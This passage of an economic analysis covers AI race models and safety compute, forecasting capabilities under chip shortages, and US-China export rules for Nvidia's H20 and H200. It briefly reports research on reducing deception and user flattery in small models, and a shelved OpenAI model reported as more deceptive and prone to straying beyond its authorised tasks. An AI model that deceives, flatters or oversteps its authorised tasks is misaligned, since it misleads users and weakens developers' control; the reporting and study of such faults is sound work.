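N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage of arriving a month early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound every lab, nobody could gain on a rival, and the hurdle would be r alone, 0.25%. Gan calculates these outcomes, with safety research at 5% of compute except in the second row:

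| | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three racing labs, 25% of compute for safety | 75% | about 16 months | 54% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| One rule for every lab | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

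Raising safety's share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, but the labs also race faster. A single rule at the same 25% share would cut the risk to about 4%. If chips became cheap and labs spent the extra on safety, faster racing would cancel part of the benefit.

Reducing the number of racing labs from three to two lowers the risk slightly more, by 22 points. A shortage might therefore reduce risk by keeping new labs out of the market, and a glut might raise it by letting them in. But Gan gives every lab the same compute however many labs there are, while in a shortage more labs have to share the same chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn (2026), is closer to that situation. In their model, firms choose once how to divide resources between speed and safety. According to Gan, they find that splitting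 a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed.

These percentages depend on the model's assumptions. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. If the starting figure were 25% instead, one rule for every lab would lower the risk to about 4%. If it were below about 12%, no value of κ would make labs race at the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5–10%, though Gan argues that the risk during a rapid takeoff should be higher than such general estimates. The labs in the model also get nothing from serving customers until the race is over, so they can put 95% of their compute into research, but a real lab that did this could not pay for its chips.

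### Which use should pay for safety

The other Gan paper leaves out rivals and examines where a regulator should find more compute for safety. Its baseline is a lab that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for serving customers, and faces a 75% risk of catastrophe. If customers give up enough compute to raise safety's share to 14.8%, the risk falls to 58%. Using more of that compute early lowers the risk to about 51%, because early knowledge protects everything later. Customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during the takeoff period.

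Taking compute from capability research also delays better models, but it can still be the better choice if the lab already does so much research that cutting some of it causes little delay. In Gan's calibration, taking compute from research becomes better than taking it from customers when research uses more than about 64% of compute. In Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, a lab like Anthropic should take compute for safety from capability research first.

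The same equations can be applied to the invented lab that protected its customers and halved both kinds of research. In Gan's model, the speed of capability research grows with the square root of its compute, so halving it slows a takeoff of 18 months to 22.1. Half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab learns from studying the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute. Halving that compute therefore leaves learning at 0.5 + 0.5 × √0.5, or about 85% of its former speed:

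| | Speed of safety learning | Length of takeoff | Safety knowledge at the end, compared with no shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 100% | 18 months | 100% |
| Shortage, half of learning needs compute | 85% | 22.1 months | 105% |
| Shortage, all learning needs compute | 71% | 22.1 months | 87% |

If half of safety learning needs no compute, the lab ends up knowing slightly more about safety than it would have without the shortage, because it has had four more months to learn. If all of it needs compute, the lab ends up knowing 13% less. Whether the shortage adds to or reduces the lab's safety knowledge depends on how much safety research needs chips. The calculation extends Gan's model, which covers only increases in safety compute, and a longer takeoff also means longer exposure to danger.

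### Where the models disagree

These models differ widely in how much compute safety requires. Safety progress takes no compute in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and in Gan's it takes compute for only half of what labs learn. In Jensen and colleagues' model, safety comes entirely from compute. A shortage looks most helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's model and least helpful in Jensen and colleagues'.

They also disagree about whether labs should know how far ahead their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that hides its new models can build a large lead before its rival responds. The findings differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners, while Fudenberg and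 Koh's firms can watch each other continuously and punish a rival that speeds up. A shortage makes compute easier to track, since labs publish large chip deals, but chip counts give only a rough idea of how capable a lab's unreleased models are.

All of these models are about catastrophes, and competition may work differently for everyday failures, such as a chatbot that gives bad legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing companies that lose money when the AI makes mistakes. Competition leads those companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. The provider may still invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit.

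Reducing catastrophic risks lacks that commercial reward. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI companies do too little safety research partly because they must pay its fixed costs up front while their rivals also benefit from the results. By this argument, cheap compute alone would not fix the problem, because a lab with more chips would still pay the whole cost of research that also helps its competitors.

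### Evidence from 2026

Safety research has started to need more compute. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and a tendency to flatter users. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. When people did all the work, a safety team without chips could still read, think and plan. Agents like these run on chips that could otherwise serve customers, so a lab short of compute has to choose between the two uses.

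This moves safety research towards the last row of the table above, where a shortage leaves a lab less prepared. It also makes a glut more useful, because a lab can run more agents within a week but cannot hire experienced researchers that fast. The evidence comes from small models and covers faults that researchers already knew how to measure, but many safety problems are harder to define. Labs also may not use the agents for safety. In Anthropic's snapshot, AI-driven research of every kind took twice as much compute as safety work.

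A second piece of evidence is that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, when chips were still scarce. The model was due for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

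The decision shows that a leading lab can hold back a finished model while competing closely with its rivals. That counts against the simplest reading of the race models, in which a lab under pressure always cuts corners on safety. It does not show that the shortage made OpenAI more careful, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done with plenty of chips. The shortage could have either encouraged or discouraged delay. A lab whose chips are all in use gives up little revenue by delaying another model. But it has already used scarce compute to build the model, and its rivals may win customers during the delay.

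The decision is also weak evidence about safety spending, because OpenAI may have run more tests, or the same tests may have shown that this model was worse. Outsiders hear about models that labs shelve more often than about warnings that labs overrule, so a list of such cases would make labs look more careful than they are.

Repeating the measurement as supply changes would give better evidence. Anthropic's 6% dates from July 2026, during the shortage, and rents began falling that autumn. If Anthropic published the figure again in 2027, and other labs did the same, the results would show whether safety's share rises when chips get cheaper. But the labs' models, revenue and rivals would also have changed, so a single rise or fall would leave the cause uncertain.

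## Forecasting AI capabilities when chip supply is uneven

Most forecasts of AI capabilities extend a past trend during which labs' compute grew quickly. To forecast the effects of a chip shortage or glut, one therefore has to estimate how much of the progress came from chips. If nearly all of it did, a shortage delays better models by almost as long as it delays the chips, but the delay is much shorter if labs can keep improving their methods on the chips they already have.

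### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Between 2019 and 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

Small changes in the doubling time have large effects over several years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 model. Eight doublings would bring that to about 166 hours, or a month of full-time work. At 218 days per doubling, AI would reach that point 4.8 years after o1's release, in 2029. If each doubling took twice as long, AI would need nearly ten years to get there.

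### Why the forecast ties capability to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to the trend if compute grew more slowly. They divide a lab's research compute into the final training run (C) and experiments (E). A third quantity, A, stands for the quality of the lab's methods. If A doubles, a training run gives a result that once took twice the compute. Researchers call growth in A algorithmic progress, and A × C effective compute. Two equations link these quantities to the time horizon, Y:

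time horizon: Y = F(A × C)

improvement of methods: dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

F is a function that turns effective compute into a horizon. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments speed up algorithmic progress, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, these two effects come into balance, and A grows λ/β times as fast as E. The paper also assumes that training and experiments take fixed shares of research compute. Then

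growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

The paper's estimates are about 0.45 for γ and about 0.95 for λ/β, so the horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. (These growth rates are logarithmic, so quadrupling every year is twice as fast as doubling.) Chips contribute to progress almost equally through larger training runs and through more experiments. If compute growth falls from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, its logarithmic rate halves, and the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every 7.

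The result holds only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share methods. A single value of γ explained 91% of the variation in horizons within the families, and 95% after a correction for large models trained on too little data for their size. Two families are a small sample, and the gains levelled off slightly among the largest models.

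For the forecast, the paper takes OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that compute grows at the 2029–2030 rate from then on. Compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows:

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
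| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability, if extra compute brings diminishing gains | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip further because AI has to cover more of the distance after growth has slowed.

### What has changed since the forecast

The forecast assumes that the horizon has grown at a constant rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in METR's horizons became 40% faster in October 2024. Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests, became 90% faster in April 2024. If the horizon can grow faster only when compute does, the growth rate of labs' research compute must have risen by 40% too. That is possible because a lab can take a larger share of the world's chips, but the world's supply was growing more slowly than in 2023.

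The paper also treats compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. When its appendix adds human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI agents now do a good deal of research work. Thomas Kwa of METR noted in July 2026 that Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He added that others at METR disagree.

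Suppose AI doubles each researcher's output every year while staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold, so research labour grows 3.2-fold. If compute grows 3.3-fold, the appendix's formula implies that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only about a third. The delays the paper projects would be correspondingly shorter.

In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

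METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this share is too high. A lab whose researchers get more done has reason to buy them more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling the rate of progress without more compute takes about 3.5 times as much labour. Once Tadepalli allows for the extra compute, AI's share falls below half.

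### Frontier models from modest training runs

The strongest challenge to the forecast comes from Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he also thinks a lab might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

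Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The two statements are compatible, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. In Whitfill and colleagues' terms, Kaplan is describing a lab that progresses through A and E while C stays modest.

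By a rough estimate from their equations, horizon growth would fall by about half if C stopped growing and E continued to grow at the old rate. Progress sped up instead, so either methods improved faster than the equations imply, or Claude's training compute was still growing below the 10²⁶ line. Anthropic has not published yearly figures that would show which explanation is right.

"Most" also leaves room for exceptions. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. He bases his estimates on prices and hardware, so they are informed guesses.

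### How much progress comes from better methods

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated algorithmic progress from outside the labs. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on one scale, using 1,324 scores. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They then assume that

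capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the gain from better methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, because models in the same family share their methods. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so a given capability needs about a sixth as much compute each year.

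Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year in total, so better methods account for just over half of the progress. Estimates of the yearly gain range from none to 50-fold. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold gain, and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold gain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold from METR's horizons, with an interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of algorithmic progress in pre-training that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author's best guess for all of training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The article acknowledges a serious weakness that Whitfill found in the author's earlier work, which assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times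 slower.

Some higher estimates of algorithmic progress measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that it fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. These estimates are a better guide to how soon a lab with fewer resources can catch up to an existing capability than to how soon the leaders will reach a new one.

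These uncertainties lead to very different forecasts. Ho and colleagues extend the capability trend in a straight line and forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. With slower compute growth, Whitfill and colleagues expect a horizon of only one month in 2033.

### Whether better methods need more chips

The distinction between chips and methods matters less if labs need chips to find better methods. Experiments use compute, and some methods may work well only in large training runs. If so, apparent algorithmic progress comes partly from having more compute.

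The most direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that Epoch AI describes. It compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of over 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the Transformer and a better balance between a model's size and its training data, and the benefits of both grow with scale. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the largest gains are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

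Larger training runs cannot explain all gains in AI capabilities. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the previous year although training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. Labs can raise capability without a larger training run by filtering their data, generating new data with existing models, or training on a stronger model's output.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the bias is small because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, which leaves little time for training runs to grow between measurements. Davidson's hypothetical example uses a longer gap of one year. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the efficiency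 gain is 3.3-fold. The lab then tests its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale and finds that the older methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match them. The gain at constant compute is therefore 2.5-fold, about three quarters of the first figure on a logarithmic scale. Davidson wants labs to publish their real numbers.

Most forecasting models handle scale poorly. *GATE*, for example, reduces algorithmic progress to one number, so it cannot represent gains that vary with scale. Relying on such a model during a chip shortage would probably lead forecasters to underestimate the delay, because methods would improve more slowly than in the years the data came from.

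### Six months without new chips

An example shows the size of the disagreement. Suppose that each year a lab's compute grows 3.3-fold and its methods become six times as efficient, so its effective compute normally grows about 20-fold a year, or about 4.4-fold in six months. Then chip deliveries stop for six months and resume at the old rate, and the missing chips never arrive.

If methods keep improving at the old pace, the lab's effective compute still grows 2.4-fold during the six-month halt in new chips. That is less than it would have reached without the halt by a factor of √3.3, or about 1.8, and the lab needs about 2.4 months at its normal pace to make up the difference. If methods improve only when new chips arrive, progress stops and the lab loses the full six months.

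The equation that Whitfill and colleagues use for methods gives a case between these two. The lab can still experiment on its old chips, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. With β = 1 and λ = 1.5, values that reproduce sixfold gains when compute grows 3.3-fold, the pace of improvement falls from sixfold a year to about 2.6-fold by the end of the halt:

| Effect of the halt on methods | Growth in effective compute over the six months | Delay when the halt ends | Delay in the long run |
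|---|---|---|---|
| They improve as fast as before | 2.4-fold | 2.4 months | 2.4 months |
| They improve more slowly, on existing chips | 1.9-fold | 3.4 months | Close to 6 months |
| They stop improving | None | 6 months | 6 months |

In the middle case, the delay keeps growing after deliveries resume because the lab never ran the experiments that needed the missing chips. A forecaster who compared models at the end of the halt would underestimate the eventual delay.

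The 2.4 months also depend on how fast methods improve. The next table applies the same calculation to the published estimates, with compute growing 3.3-fold a year and methods unaffected by the halt:

| Estimate | Efficiency gain a year | Share of progress from methods | Delay from a six-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 37% | 3.8 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 51% | 2.9 months |
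| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 60% | 2.4 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 66% | 2.0 months |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 77% | 1.4 months |

The delay varies by less than two and a half months across this range. Whether methods depend on new chips matters more, changing the delay by up to 3.6 months at sixfold gains, but researchers have measured that dependence less well.

### How uneven supply could produce jumps

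The example assumed that the missing chips were lost for good, but late chips often arrive together, as the H100 servers did in 2024. If all the missing chips arrived on the last day of the halt, the lab's compute would rise 1.8-fold at once. If its methods had kept improving, the lab would soon return to its old trend. Outsiders would see half a year of slow progress and then a sudden gain equal to about 2.4 months of progress, although the long-run trend had not changed.

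Methods that need scale make such jumps larger. In the Transformer comparison, a lab that moved from 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ operations increased its compute 30-fold, but an LSTM would have needed about a 124-fold increase to keep up. A lab may therefore find that an idea it dismissed after small runs is valuable once it has a larger cluster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that researchers took until 2022 to correct the balance between model size and data partly because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large.

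A lab can also create a jump in capabilities without new chips by moving capacity from customers to training. If a lab with 100 units of compute uses 60 for customers, 36 for experiments and 4 for its final training run, moving 8 units from customers to that run for a few months would triple the run's compute. This would add about as much as 4.4 months of normal progress, and customers would lose only 13% of their capacity. Conversely, a lab that takes on many new customers may have to shrink or postpone its next run just as its revenue makes it appear to be ahead.

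Improvements in training methods also have to wait for the next training run. Nesov estimates that methods that became available in 2026, after Anthropic had trained the base of its Fable 5 model, are worth about as much as tripling compute. Even if Anthropic's researchers had found these methods one at a time, the public would see the gain only after the company trained a new base model. Dario Amodei announced at the end of November that Anthropic would delay its next frontier pretraining run by at least six weeks for safety reasons, so a forecaster who looked only at chip supply would expect that model too early.

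### Whether new clusters came before jumps

Labs rarely publish when a cluster started work or which model used it, so the cases are few and the causes uncertain. New figures on pretraining loss help. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures its errors, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's losses in November, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's in December. 机器之心 gives the figures together with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The two labs measure loss on different data, so their losses cannot be compared with each other:

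| Lab | Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The jump from GPT-4o to o1 in late 2024 came from reinforcement learning, with no improvement in pretraining. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as its largest model when it came out in February 2025, had a much lower loss but still scored below o1. Ho and colleagues found that extrapolating the existing trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because labs adopted reasoning models like o1 so quickly. Chip data would not have corrected that forecast, because the main change was in how labs used their chips.

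xAI is the clearest case of a new cluster that preceded a jump. The company started its first Memphis data centre, Colossus, in 2024 and built it up rapidly. Grok 4, which followed in July 2025, scored level with OpenAI's o3 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, behind only GPT-5. The chips brought xAI close to the frontier but did not keep it there, and by 2026 it was renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

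The biggest jump of early 2026 is harder to explain. Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from a graph that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on the ECI, a gain that would have taken about six months at the previous pace. Colossus 1 cannot account for the jump, because Anthropic rented it a month later. Anthropic may have used another new cluster, but it has not disclosed one.

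The size of an apparent jump also depends on where the trend is assumed to break. If the break is at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. If it is one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to only 28.8 points a year. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method for detecting accelerations raised a false alarm 38% of the time.

After the Colossus deal in May, the scores of Anthropic's internal models rose from 175.8 in August to 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. The November score was 6.9 points above that of the best model Anthropic had released. The timing is consistent with Anthropic using the new cluster for a training run that took some months. But Colossus 1 added only about a quarter to Anthropic's December 2025 compute, and Anthropic doubled some customers' usage limits at the same time. Nesov's explanation, that Anthropic trained a new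 base model with better methods, fits the evidence at least as well.

OpenAI's figures are the best evidence against a simple link between chip supply and AI progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI's compute growth did not accelerate similarly. Epoch AI expected its compute to grow about fourfold in 2026, as it had in 2025. OpenAI could have moved compute into pretraining from other uses, but the acceleration still shows how much a lab's pretraining progress can change during a chip shortage. Capabilities did not speed up to the same degree, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), so forecasters cannot infer capabilities directly from loss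 either.

### What forecasters can learn from chip data

Orders are the earliest sign of future supply but the least reliable, because some are phantom orders that never become deliveries. Suppose the world has compute equal to 20 million H100s and buyers have ordered the equivalent of another 46 million for delivery within a year. If every order is filled, total compute will reach 3.3 times its current level. If a third of the orders are phantoms, only about 31 million H100 equivalents will arrive, and the total will reach about 2.5 times.

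A forecaster who believed the orders would then expect too much progress. If capability follows compute, as in the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon doubles every 9 months instead of every 7, and AI falls 2.7 months behind the forecast in a year. If methods improve sixfold a year regardless of compute, it falls only about one month behind. The error is largest in a shortage, when buyers inflate their orders most. In a glut, cancelled orders wrongly make it look as if progress is about to stop.

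Factory output is a slower indicator, but it is harder to inflate. TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before the finished accelerators ship, so its AI chip sales give about four months' notice of deliveries. They give longer notice of capabilities, because a lab must install the chips and then train on them. Data centre delays can still make forecasts based on these sales wrong, because a lab can't run experiments on chips it has nowhere to install.

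GPU rents can rise because chip factories fall behind, which delays progress, or because better models bring in more customers, which is a sign of progress. Rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, just as OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, so a forecaster who took the increase as a sign of slower progress would have been wrong. Rents are more useful when combined with data on chip deliveries, because a supply shock is the more likely cause if rents rise while deliveries fall. Rents for large clusters are also a better guide to frontier training than average rents.

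Contract terms are the most informative of these signals, especially when the buyer must pay for capacity whether it uses it or not, because that makes phantom orders expensive. For example, the $69.8 billion that Anthropic owed for the 12 months after September 2026 was about 1.8 times its annualized third-quarter compute bill. The sum may include some costs other than compute, and Anthropic often buys more at short notice, so 1.8 is a rough guide to the minimum growth in its compute spending rather than a forecast. The length of a contract also matters, since compute rented for three months can support one training run but not a research programme.

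None of these data show how a lab divides its chips between customers, experiments and training, although that division can change the size of a training run threefold in the example above. Labs' own loss figures are a more direct guide to capability, and Kaplan considers them useful for predicting how strong a model will be once pretraining ends. He opposes using loss by itself as a limit on AI development, because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning and a lab could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. If labs ever agree to such a limit, forecasters will also face the risk that labs manipulate their loss figures.

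## Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips in China

A government can change a lab's chip supply much faster than a factory can. On 9 April 2025 the United States told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 accelerator in China, and shipments stopped. Since then Washington and Beijing have opened and closed the trade several times, and each change has been a supply shock for Chinese developers.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. The chip has less than a sixth of the H100's peak arithmetic speed, which kept it under the limits, but its fast memory makes it good at running models for customers. Nvidia sells the much stronger H200 worldwide. It has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory.

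### Two governments, two permissions

| Period | Washington | Beijing | Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January to 9 April 2025 | Allowed the H20 | Allowed it | $4.6 billion of H20s |
| May to July 2025 | Required licences, and began reviewing applications in late July | Questioned the H20's security | No H20s |
| August to October 2025 | Had licensed some buyers | Urged companies not to buy | About $50 million of H20s |
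| December 2025 to July 2026 | Approved the H200 | Withheld import approval | Very few H200s |
| August to October 2026 | Kept the H200 licences | Let in small batches | $2.4 billion, from the chip family that includes the H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricted data centres abroad that serve Chinese customers | Still withheld large imports | Shipments stopped |

The H20 brought in about 12% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter when the licence rule was introduced. According to NVIDIA (2025), the company could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the following one. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy.

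After the US relented on H20 sales to China, Chinese authorities discouraged purchases of the chip. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and in August officials urged Chinese firms to avoid it. Fortune (2025) reports that the Trump administration also planned to take 15% of the proceeds but had published no regulation to do so. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, thought that H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the following quarter if tensions eased. Actual sales were about 1% of that, which Nvidia attributed to geopolitics and growing competition in China in its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

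President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January his administration began reviewing applications case by case. By May it had approved ten firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. But *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August.

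H200 sales in China need permission from both the American and Chinese governments, so the stricter government sets the limit. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 H200s, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). That comes to a million for ten companies. The Information reported in July that Beijing's approvals might total fewer than 200,000. If so, doubling the American allowance would not have sent more chips to the mainland.

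The $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to 25 October 2026 made up 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue. On 17 November Kress, interim chief executive since Jensen Huang's resignation, said that shipments had stopped and that Nvidia's forecast included none. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Why a chip made for one market is risky stock

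The newsvendor rule, which balances the cost of having too little stock against the cost of having too much, shows what a possible ban does to a chip like the H20. Suppose that a chip costs $4,000 to make and sells for $12,000 in a single country. Each missing chip loses the seller $8,000 of profit, and each leftover chip wastes $4,000, so the best stock is the one that has a 2/3 chance of being enough. Demand lies between 200,000 and 600,000 chips, with every value equally likely, unless a ban reduces it to nothing:

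| Chance of a ban before the chips sell | Best stock | Loss if the ban comes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 467,000 | – |
| 25% | 422,000 | $1.7 billion |
| 50% | 333,000 | $1.3 billion |
| Above 67% | None | – |

With a profit margin this high, building a large stock is profitable on average even when there is a 50% chance of a ban, so a big write-off after a ban is weak evidence that the seller misjudged the risk. If the chip had buyers elsewhere, a ban in one country would cost the seller little, and it could almost ignore that risk when deciding how many to make.

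The H20 had few buyers outside China. Nvidia first expected a charge of $5.5 billion but reduced it to $4.5 billion by reusing some materials. In August, NVIDIA (2025) reported that it had sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million, or 4%, of the charge.

Production time adds to the risk because a ban strands chips that are still being made as well as those in the warehouse. The best time to react is before wafer production starts, as Nvidia did in March 2026 when it moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to Rubin. The move carried little risk because, during a shortage, a Rubin chip that one customer turns down has many other buyers.

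Finished H200s are safer to hold than H20s because other countries can use them, but they lose value as newer chips arrive.

### Why buyers stockpile before a ban

A buyer who expects a ban has the opposite problem. Buying a chip a year early costs money, since it ties up cash and the chip ages before anyone uses it. Suppose that this costs a quarter of the purchase price, and that after a ban the buyer would have to pay three times the old price on the unofficial market. The ban would then add twice the old price to the bill, so buying early pays if

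chance of a ban × 2 > 0.25,

or whenever the chance is above 12.5%. A tripling is realistic. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a source who saw eight-card H200 servers on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. (Dearer memory probably caused part of the increase.)

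A threatened ban thus leads sellers to hold less stock just when buyers want more, and chips can run short before any rule changes.

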